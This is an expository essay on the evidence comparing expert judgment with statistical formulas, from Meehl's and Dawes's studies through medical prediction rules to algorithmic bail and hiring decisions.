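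The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early contests in his 1954 book. He counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chooses them, as quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. The exception later turned out to be a tie, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

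### Parolees, freshmen and psychiatric patients

The earliest contest Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the type of crime, and counted the facts that experts considered favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Meehl's book gives the share of predictions that were right.

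| Prediction | Burgess's count | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will succeed on parole | 76% | 85% | 80% |
| Will fail on parole | 69% | 30% | 51% |

The psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than Burgess's count when they predicted success and much less accurate when they predicted failure. A parole board that kept in prison everyone the first psychiatrist expected to fail would have been wrong about 70% of them. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful and make no prediction, whereas Burgess's count produced a prediction for every man.

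Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting first-term grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had both numbers as well as personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For women, the predictions were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors. For men, the correlations were 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. Meehl called this difference insignificant in 1954, though he and Grove later counted it as a significant win for the equation. The counsellors did not predict better than the equation for either group, even though they had more information.

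The gap was much larger in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Phyllis Wittman scored patients on 30 items from their histories and psychiatric examinations, and used her judgment to set the points for each item. Her scale predicted correctly for about 81% of all 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. So the formula outperformed the psychiatrists by adding up, in a fixed way, soft data that they already had.

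Meehl cautioned that nearly all these studies tested predictions of success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a serious mental illness, and that little was known about how skilled the experts were. He also noted that some researchers had fitted a formula's weights to the same people whose outcomes it then "predicted", which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

### What the meta-analyses found

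*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 of the many studies that followed, covering medical diagnosis, job performance, violence and many other outcomes. It excluded studies in which the expert and the formula made predictions about different people, and studies in which experts could skip the hard cases. In most of the 136, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and no study gave them less.

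On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. To exclude trivial differences, the team counted a study as a win only if the gap was at least about as large as 60% of predictions being right versus 50%, or a correlation of 0.57 versus 0.50.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) focused on mental health practitioners. It took 92 results from 67 studies spanning 56 years of research, and 48 of those results met its strictest criteria. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports how those 48 results divided.

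| | Grove and colleagues | Ægisdóttir and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula better | 64 of 136 studies (47%) | 52% of 48 results |
| About equal | 64 (47%) | 38% |
| Expert better | 8 (6%) | 10% |

The first column depends somewhat on the method of analysis. Grove and colleagues give ranges of 33 to 47% for substantial wins by the formula and 6 to 16% for substantial wins by the expert. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that formulas had an average advantage of 13%, and Palo Alto University reports that this rose to 17% for predictions of violence or crime.

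These averages show a modest advantage for formulas almost everywhere. In about half the studies, a hospital or college would have noticed little difference in accuracy. Grove and Meehl would still choose the formula in those cases because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

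Training and experience made little difference to how well experts did relative to the formula. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, possibly because an interview leaves a strong impression regardless of how well it predicts the outcome. The eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information, but eight studies are too few to reveal a pattern even if there is one.

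A few experts may predict better than a formula even when the average expert does not. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office and an equation predicted the grades of 100 freshmen, and one of the three people was more accurate than the equation. In a study by Richard Melton, three of 14 counsellors beat the equation. Chance could explain both results. Meehl pointed out that someone has to come top even in a group of equally mediocre guessers, so researchers would have to test the winners repeatedly to learn whether they were skilled or lucky. A hospital that wanted to rely on its best diagnostician would also need to track its doctors' accuracy over repeated cases.

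### How noise lowers a judge's accuracy

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts applicants' grades from their test scores, school marks and references. She knows how much weight each deserves, but she applies the weights slightly differently each time. She predicts lower grades for an average applicant after reading an excellent application, or gives references more weight before lunch than after.

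Psychologists describe such a judge with the lens model equation, which Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use to compare people with formulas:

accuracy = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²).

Accuracy here is the correlation between the tutor's predictions and the grades. The other letters are also correlations.

- R is the correlation between the grades and the best weighted sum of the cues.
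- S is the tutor's consistency, the correlation between her predictions and the weighted sum that best describes them.
- G is the correlation between her weighted sum and the best one.
- C is the correlation between what her weighted sum leaves out of her predictions and what the best one leaves out of the grades.

If the best weighting has a correlation of 0.6 with grades, the tutor uses exactly those weights, and her departures from them are pure noise, then R is 0.6, G is 1 and C is 0. With a consistency of 0.75, she reaches

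1 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

A formula that uses only her weights has a consistency of 1, so its predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with grades. It accounts for 36% of the variation in grades, compared with her 20%.

Researchers can fit a weighted sum to a judge's predictions and then use the sum in the judge's place, a method psychologists call bootstrapping. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists used patients' answers to a questionnaire to tell neurotic from psychotic patients, and the method improved on 26 of them. When 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, the sum fitted to each student's predictions did better than that student.

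The usual gain is smaller than the tutor's 0.15. Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies with 52 tasks and found an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). In the studies where they could correct for unreliable measurement and similar problems, the overall estimate rose to 0.23. But in one study, of people forecasting temperature and rain, the copies gained nothing. Removing noise helps only if there is enough of it and the judge's departures from her own formula are mostly noise.

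### Adding up without weighing

The copied formula still depends on the judge's weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked whether those weights were worth copying. He and Bernard Corrigan compared them with random weights and with equal weights. In both cases they made each cue count in the right direction, so a higher test score, for example, always raised the predicted grade.

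The table gives the correlations between predictions and actual results. The last column shows how regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the best weights from past cases, performed on new cases.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
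| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. Equal weights did better still, and in three of the four comparisons they also beat regression.

Equal weights work because several weak cues, simply added up, can make a fairly good predictor. If each of m cues has a correlation of c with the result, and the cues have an average correlation of r with one another, then their sum has a correlation of

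m × c / √(m + m × (m − 1) × r).

Three cues that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the result and 0.2 with one another have a correlation of 0.44 with the result when combined. Changing the weights moderately makes little difference, because an applicant who scores high on most cues ranks near the top with any of these weights. Even the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which give double weight to different cues, have a correlation of 0.8 with each other if X and Y are unrelated.

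Cues must be on a common scale before they are added. Dawes describes one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so grades hardly affect the total. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that sums of raw scores did less well than properly weighted formulas.

Regression needs many past cases before its estimated weights predict better than equal ones, for the same reason that a clinic with few records should use the national average. Dawes suggests that it can take as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue. Equal weights predicted grades better than regression did in a sample of 90 students with ten cues, or nine students per cue. Regression was clearly better for the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were 861 patients and 11 cues, or 78 patients per cue.

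Much of the formulas' advantage therefore comes from consistency rather than sophisticated reasoning. For the Illinois judges, applying their own weights consistently raised the correlation by 0.17, and switching to equal weights added another 0.10. For the psychiatric diagnoses, the same two steps added only 0.03 each, and most of the improvement came from estimating better weights. None of these formulas represented beliefs or maximised expected utility, so the success of simple point tallies is weak evidence that a machine closer to the axioms of rational choice would do even better.

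Even a tally depends on people to choose the cues and measure them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on their ratings of the features predicted survival. Dawes concludes that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

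Some of the simplest rules need almost no expertise. Dawes reports a study in which one partner from each of 42 couples recorded how often the couple had sex and how often they argued. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. The rule "more sex than arguments" was therefore right for 40 of the 42. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cautions that if couples rate their happiness after counting, the count may affect the rating. One woman in a later study decided on a divorce after seeing her count.

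In another of Dawes's examples, 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80% right, and only nine officers did better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the officers, because they had five ratios to consider and didn't know which would work best, while Dawes chose the best one after the results were known.

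### The professor with a broken leg

A formula uses only the cues that somebody put into it. Meehl imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on his habits predicts that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will expect him to stay at home. The formula misses the injury because he had never broken his leg before, so records of his past Fridays don't include it.

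In the lens model, a judge who spots broken-leg cases has a C above zero. With R at 0.6 and S at 0.75, the equation's second term is about 0.53 × C, so the admissions tutor needs a C of about 0.28 to make up the 0.15 she loses through inconsistency. If her C is higher than that, replacing her with a formula would make the predictions worse. Her noise and her insights both lower S, and nobody can tell them apart from her predictions alone.

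Experts can also overestimate how often a case involves an exceptional fact, such as a broken leg, that justifies overriding the formula. Suppose a formula that predicts whether parolees will reoffend is right in 70% of cases. Each time a parole officer reverses a prediction, she either corrects an error or creates one. To get more cases right than the formula does alone, she has to reverse a group of predictions that are wrong more than half the time, although only 30% of all its predictions are wrong. If the formula were right in 90% of cases, errors would have to be more than five times as common in that group as they are overall.

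The evidence suggests that experts seldom manage this. Some of Melton's counsellors knew the equation's prediction before they made their own, but their final predictions still tended to be less accurate than the equation's, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Seeing the equation's figures did bring the counsellors who predicted badly on their own up to the level of the good ones. In the studies that Grove and colleagues combined, most experts had additional information in which they could have found broken legs, but experts were clearly more accurate in only a few of the studies.

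These studies do not directly count "broken legs", the exceptional cases that a formula misses. The rarer an exception is, the less it changes an average, even when it matters greatly to the person concerned. Meehl proposed recording each case that a clinician says is different and later working out how often she was right. A clinic could then let her overrule the formula on the kinds of case where her record is good.

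Without such records, experts' memories are a poor guide. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who did better. A formula's errors can look absurd to someone who knows a fact it left out, while clinicians can usually give a plausible explanation for theirs. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it carelessly, get a small tip and conclude that he is a good judge of customers.

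### Doctors who have examined the patient

Experts have a better chance of noticing something unusual when they meet the person than when they only read a file. In most of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann combined, the judges worked from written descriptions. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of real patients, with 46 comparisons between doctors' judgment and rules for diagnosing conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis.

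The rules were less successful than Burgess's count. The rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases in 36 comparisons, and in nine of those the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases than the doctors in eight comparisons. It missed fewer in only two, and in both it raised more false alarms.

One of the larger studies compared doctors with a rule, and it shows how hard it can be to say which predicts better. It covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lungs, of whom 561 did. Doctors estimated each patient's probability of a clot, and the researchers counted any estimate under 15% as ruling one out. The rule ruled out a clot only if the patient had none of a list of warning signs. The patient numbers below are calculated from the error rates that Sanders and colleagues report.

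| | Doctors | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a clot whom they ruled out | about 160 | about 20 |
| Patients without a clot whom they did not rule out | about 2,350 | about 5,680 |

If everyone who was not ruled out had a scan, the rule would find about 140 more clots than the doctors, but it would also lead to about 3,300 more scans of people without a clot, or about 24 for each extra clot found. Whether that is better depends on how dangerous a missed clot is and on the expense, radiation and delay of the scans. The doctors might have got a similar result by ruling out a clot only when they judged its probability to be below, say, 3%. Sanders and colleagues think that different thresholds probably explain most of the differences they found.

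The doctors may have done better than in the earlier meta-analyses for several reasons. They had examined the patients, and in most comparisons the study had them record a standard list of signs first, which may have made their judgments more consistent. The researchers also tested each rule on patients from a different time or place from those used to build it. However, 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. One common problem was that the researchers who applied the rule may have already known the diagnosis. That would favour the rule, so it is unlikely to explain the doctors' results.

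### Did the scoring decide the winner?

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts that formulas usually win but thinks the contest is "rigged". He argues that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" when, as in Meehl's question, there is a short list of possible outcomes, the data are in a form a machine can read, and judges score predictions by their average success.

Recht's proof begins by grouping people whose recorded data are identical. Suppose 100 parolees have the same record and 30 of them reoffend. A method that uses only the record has to give all 100 the same prediction. If the score is the squared error, the best prediction is 0.3, the rate in the group, and its average error is 0.21. With a different scoring rule the best prediction might differ, but it would still depend only on that rate. The same is true in every group, so the best possible method is a table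 of rates. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines which procedure is best.

Suppose a psychiatrist instead gives half of these men a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. If she cannot tell which men are more likely to reoffend, her average error rises to 0.25. But if 10% of the first half and 50% of the second half reoffend, her error falls to 0.17, and she beats the table. She can do this only by using information that is not in the record. Recht's proof rules this out because it assumes that both sides have the same data.

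In most real contests, the experts had more information than the formula, so no theorem prevented them from winning. They still rarely won, and that has to be an empirical finding about experts.

The proof also concerns the best table anyone could draw up after seeing the results, while a real formula has to work in advance. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts divide people into 2,097,152 possible groups, and he had 3,000 parolees. Most groups would have been empty, so he could not have relied on the rate within each one. He added up points instead, and Recht's argument does not guarantee that adding up points will beat a psychiatrist. The diagnostic rules met all three of Recht's conditions and seldom beat the doctors, so meeting the conditions does not ensure that a formula will beat the experts.

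Recht is more convincing about what the contests cover. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and a formula's success at predicting whether a patient will relapse doesn't show that it could explain why she is unhappy. Recht also warns that formulas become outdated as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. A contest held when a formula is new would not reveal this decline. Experts can become outdated too, but they may notice that their patients have changed.

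The psychologist Gordon Allport raised the objection to averages before Recht did. He argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, we cannot conclude that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life will determine what he does. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a patient who asks her surgeon how often an operation succeeds and how many people die from it. They argue that she would have good reason to find another surgeon if the surgeon replied that she was unique and that statistics did not apply to her.

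They admit that the data alone do not determine which group to compare the patient with. She belongs to many groups at once, such as women, people over sixty and people with diabetes, and each may have a different success rate. Scoring by averages also hides which people the errors affect, although a contest can still use averages while reporting results separately for different groups or giving some errors more weight.

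### What changes with language models

Two of Recht's three conditions are less restrictive for a language model than for Burgess's count. Recht notes that such models can process patients' electronic records, so "machine-readable" now includes a nurse's free-text description of how a patient seemed. A language model can also answer an open question, such as what disease a patient has, without a list of options. But it doesn't automatically share a formula's main advantage, which is that irrelevant details don't change the total of its points. The stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected became less coherent when a user mentioned her coffee.

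The form of the contest can also favour one side. When doctors and a language model diagnose patients from written cases, somebody has already questioned the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down. Dawes found that people are good at this part of the work and bad at combining the findings afterwards. Written cases mainly test the combining, so a model that diagnoses them better than doctors do might still do worse than a doctor at seeing patients, which requires deciding what to ask and where to press. When answers are open-ended, the result can also depend on whether a marker accepts "pneumonia" when the patient had tuberculosis of the lungs.

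Forecasts of public events can be scored against a known result, such as an election outcome or a price. But a model's data may already include reports of the event it is asked to predict. Live tournaments prevent this by collecting all forecasts before anyone knows the results. For a fair comparison, they must also give people and models the same questions on the same day, because a forecast made a week later can use another week of news.

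### Predicting a result and choosing what to do

Clinicians sometimes object that their job is to change what happens to patients rather than predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it will improve the patient's chances. But most of these contests tested a different kind of prediction. Wittman's scale, for example, predicted which patients would get better after electroshock, but not which of them would have got better without it.

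Take two patients and a treatment that prevents relapse in some people.

| | Chance of relapse without treatment | Chance of relapse with treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First patient | 60% | 58% |
| Second patient | 30% | 10% |

A formula that predicted relapse accurately would rank the first patient highest, and a clinic with one treatment place might give it to her, even though the treatment helps the second patient ten times as much. The formula could predict relapse better than the clinic's psychiatrists in every contest and still lead the clinic to treat the wrong person. To find out how much the treatment helps each kind of patient, the clinic would have to compare similar people who did and did not receive it.

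Choosing an action also requires deciding what matters. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the city's police should carry. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from shooting back, while civil liberties groups objected to the injuries the proposed bullet would cause. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which effects they cared about, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each effect, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure people than the one the police were using, and the city adopted it.

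The equal weights in Denver served a different purpose from those in Dawes's predictions of grades. An admissions office that weights test scores and school marks equally can later check its predictions against students' results, but no later result could show that an attacker's injuries should count as much as a police officer's safety. The method worked partly because the choice was easier than the argument had suggested. Only eight bullets were not plainly worse than another, so any weights would have picked one of those eight.

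These contests also don't measure the effects of working with a formula for years. Recht warns that practitioners who defer to formulas all day may lose their expertise, grow tired of filling in forms and stop paying attention. That could eventually make the formulas less accurate too, since some depend on experts' careful observations. Wittman's scale used psychiatrists' ratings, and Einhorn's regression used what pathologists saw under a microscope.

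## Past decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring compared with an algorithm's

Courts, hospitals and employers keep records of their decisions, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. Unlike many expert forecasts in prediction contests, these decisions affected people. Researchers can train an algorithm on some of the cases, work out what it would have decided in the others, and estimate whether the results would have been better.

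The estimate is difficult because a decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge jails a man until his trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court on his own. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The records therefore show outcomes only for the people someone chose to release or hire, a problem known as selective labels. (A label is the recorded result that an algorithm learns to predict.)

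Suppose 100 young defendants have identical criminal records, but 20 of them have a gang tattoo, which the records don't mention. A judge notices the tattoos, jails those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom 8 miss their court dates. An algorithm trained on the records of the 80 released would predict 10 missed dates if all 100 were released. If 15 of the 20 with tattoos would have missed court, the actual number would be 23.

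Older comparisons had the same problem. Burgess studied 3,000 men whom a parole board had already chosen to release, so his results provide no evidence about the prisoners it kept in prison.

### A lenient judge and a strict one

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by letting the algorithm only choose more people to jail from those whom judges released. The records show what those people did while they were free.

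Suppose a rota assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges, so the two groups are similar. One judge releases 90 and the other releases 80. The researchers then use the algorithm to choose which ten of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail.

| | Released | Missed court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, after the algorithm jails ten more | 80 | 12 |

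Six of the ten people the algorithm picked had missed court. Ten people picked at random would have included two who missed court, on average, leaving 16 missed dates. The strict judge therefore did better than chance but worse than the algorithm. The last two rows have the same release rate, so neither the judge nor the algorithm can do better just by jailing more people.

The comparison fails if the rota gives one judge more dangerous defendants than the others. It also fails if the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting risks that the records omit, because her skill would then account for some of the success in the last row.

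### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this method to study bail decisions in New York City. Their 2017 working paper describes 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whom a judge could release or hold before trial. In the sample they analysed, judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released later failed to appear in court.

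New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the algorithm was trained to predict missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call these "crime" for convenience, so their main New York figures for crime measure missed court dates. The algorithm used the current charge, the defendant's criminal record, past failures to appear, and age, which was the only demographic fact it had. It combined many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The team set aside about 444,000 cases for training and tested the algorithm on about 111,000 others.

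Judges' decisions differed most from the algorithm's for the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk of missing court. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, and police rearrested 62.7%, including 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery.

If the judges recognised these risks but still thought jail was worse, a stricter judge should have jailed the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The extra people jailed by this second group could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

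On average, the four stricter groups of judges jailed a share of defendants 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient group did, and had 18.7% less crime. If they had jailed defendants in the order the algorithm ranked them, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with an increase of only 6.3 points. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as jailing 48.2% as many people, counting only the extra people jailed. With the algorithm's ranking, the stricter judges could also have jailed as many people as they did and reduced crime by 32.9%.

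The team trained another algorithm only on people the lenient judges had released, to check whether those judges were better at recognizing and jailing defendants with hidden risks. If they had been, the algorithm would have underestimated how often defendants released by stricter judges missed court, but its predictions were about right.

### When the algorithm can also release people

The best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked every defendant and could release people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could reduce crime, measured as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Under the judges, defendants missed about 113 court dates per 1,000 defendants, so a 24.7% reduction would mean about 28 fewer.

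For this simulation, the team had to assume that people in jail would have behaved like similar people whom judges released, which is false in the tattoo example. They therefore also tried a worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The reduction in crime shrank to about 14%, and the reduction in jailing to about 19%. There were still gains because most of the improvement came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their behaviour was on record.

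Logistic regression, an older and simpler method that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability, also outperformed the judges and achieved much of the gain. The decision trees' gains were 25% larger. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict whom the judges would jail, without using data on who had missed court. Jailing the people this algorithm rated most likely to be jailed achieved roughly half the improvement over the judges that jailing by predicted risk did.

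The copy worked because it applied the judges' habits without the random variation, as the copies of admissions judges did in earlier comparisons. Judges could also see a defendant's manner and clothes, but on average, whatever they considered beyond the records made their decisions worse.

The judges also received a recommendation from a local non-profit organisation, based on a six-item checklist. But the checklist predicted missed court dates only modestly well, and the judges seem to have given it little weight.

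Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation with 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. This time they counted both new arrests and missed court dates as "crime". The algorithm could have reduced either crime by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%. The data did not identify the judges, so the team could not repeat the comparison of lenient and strict judges.

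### Aims that the algorithm leaves out

A judge might release a mother who has a 30% chance of missing court because nobody else can look after her children, and jail a man with a 25% chance because he has threatened a witness. An algorithm that counts only missed court dates would treat these decisions as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. They chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow aim. In sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, an algorithm that predicts reoffending better than they do would not necessarily make better decisions.

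The team tested whether judges might have accepted more missed court dates to prevent worse crimes. When the algorithm ranked people only by their risk of missing court, it also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes reduced arrests for them by 57.3% and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

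Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities. The algorithm had no information about race, but 90.1% of the people it jailed belonged to minority groups, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When it was required to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did, almost all of the reduction in crime remained. It could also jail a smaller share of minority defendants than the judges did and still reduce crime.

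Some judges may have considered a defendant's job or family for reasons other than risk, though the law allowed them to consider these only if they affected the risk. The records included neither, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. The decisions of the judges who received the guidelines agreed with them more often. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing their aims well would have had no reason to change.

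But judges may follow advice without believing that they had misjudged the risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how risky certain decisions are for the judge. For example, a judge may be more willing to release a defendant if she can point to official advice should the defendant later be accused of another crime. The Philadelphia result is therefore weak evidence that judges had no other aims.

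### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations assume that judges would always follow the algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the US mid-Atlantic where judges received recommendations and could override them. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as prior convictions and age at first arrest, and recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode about 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its jail recommendations.

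The researchers compared judges using an algorithm with the algorithm alone. They measured misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. To work out how the algorithm would have done alone, they needed the misconduct rate among everyone below a given risk score, including people whom judges had jailed. They could observe that rate directly if a judge had released everyone below the score. For most scores, they had to estimate it by plotting each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, and extending the trend to a release rate of 100%.

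They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge overrode recommendations only because she preferred to release more people, the people she released would have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release. The rates would differ only if she disagreed with the algorithm about who was risky.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm alone had decided. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better, though the share who did worse could plausibly be as low as 78% given sampling error. A more complex algorithm, like the one in the New York study, lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points.

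Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. This estimate is much less certain, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released, which is surprisingly low. But if the rate for everyone were 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, the figure for people in jail would be about 21%, and judges would have jailed people who were riskier than average. In New York, judges' choices were better than random.

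The judges had little chance to discover an exceptional fact like Professor Glotz's broken leg. They generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. By contrast, the doctors who did about as well as diagnostic rules in Sanders and colleagues' review had examined their patients.

### What the better judges did differently

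The researchers compared each judge's earlier and later cases to test whether the better judges were just lucky. Judges whose estimated misconduct rate was one percentage point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases averaged about 0.7 points above it in the second half. At least some of the difference between judges therefore came from skill or another lasting feature of how they worked.

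The estimates for individual judges were too uncertain to identify exactly which ones beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared judges who had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm with all the others, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group may include some judges who did worse than the algorithm.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases. They did not differ significantly in experience, race, gender, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among the eight characteristics tested. If the tests were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance about a third of the time.

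The groups differed more clearly in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built an algorithm to imitate each group's decisions, using the facts available to the original algorithm. The two copies performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the original algorithm. High-skill judges did better than their copy, which in lens model terms means that their departures from a formula contained some insight. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which means that their departures were mostly noise.

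For example, low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate in unrelated cases was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no clear change. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the high-skill group reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

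High-skill judges may also have changed defendants' behavior. They used money bail less, and were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision prevented some misconduct, these judges' defendants could have had less of it even if the judges were no better at predicting it.

Different aims are a less likely explanation. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges also weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally.

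### Managers and doctors

Overrides had a similar result in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to override the test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average.

The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. An early draft found that testing increased this by about 15%. The researchers checked output per hour at some of the firms and thought it unlikely that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. Because the study compares managers' averages, it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. It also measures only the firms' gains, so it doesn't show what happened to the applicants they turned away.

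Selective labels limit what a hiring algorithm can learn. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) argues that an algorithm trained on past hiring will remove human biases only if the past decisions were noisy enough, even though noise makes those decisions worse. Suppose managers never hire anyone without a degree. Their records don't show how such people would perform, and an algorithm trained to imitate the managers would reject them too. If managers occasionally hire one on a whim, an algorithm trained on performance can learn that they do well.

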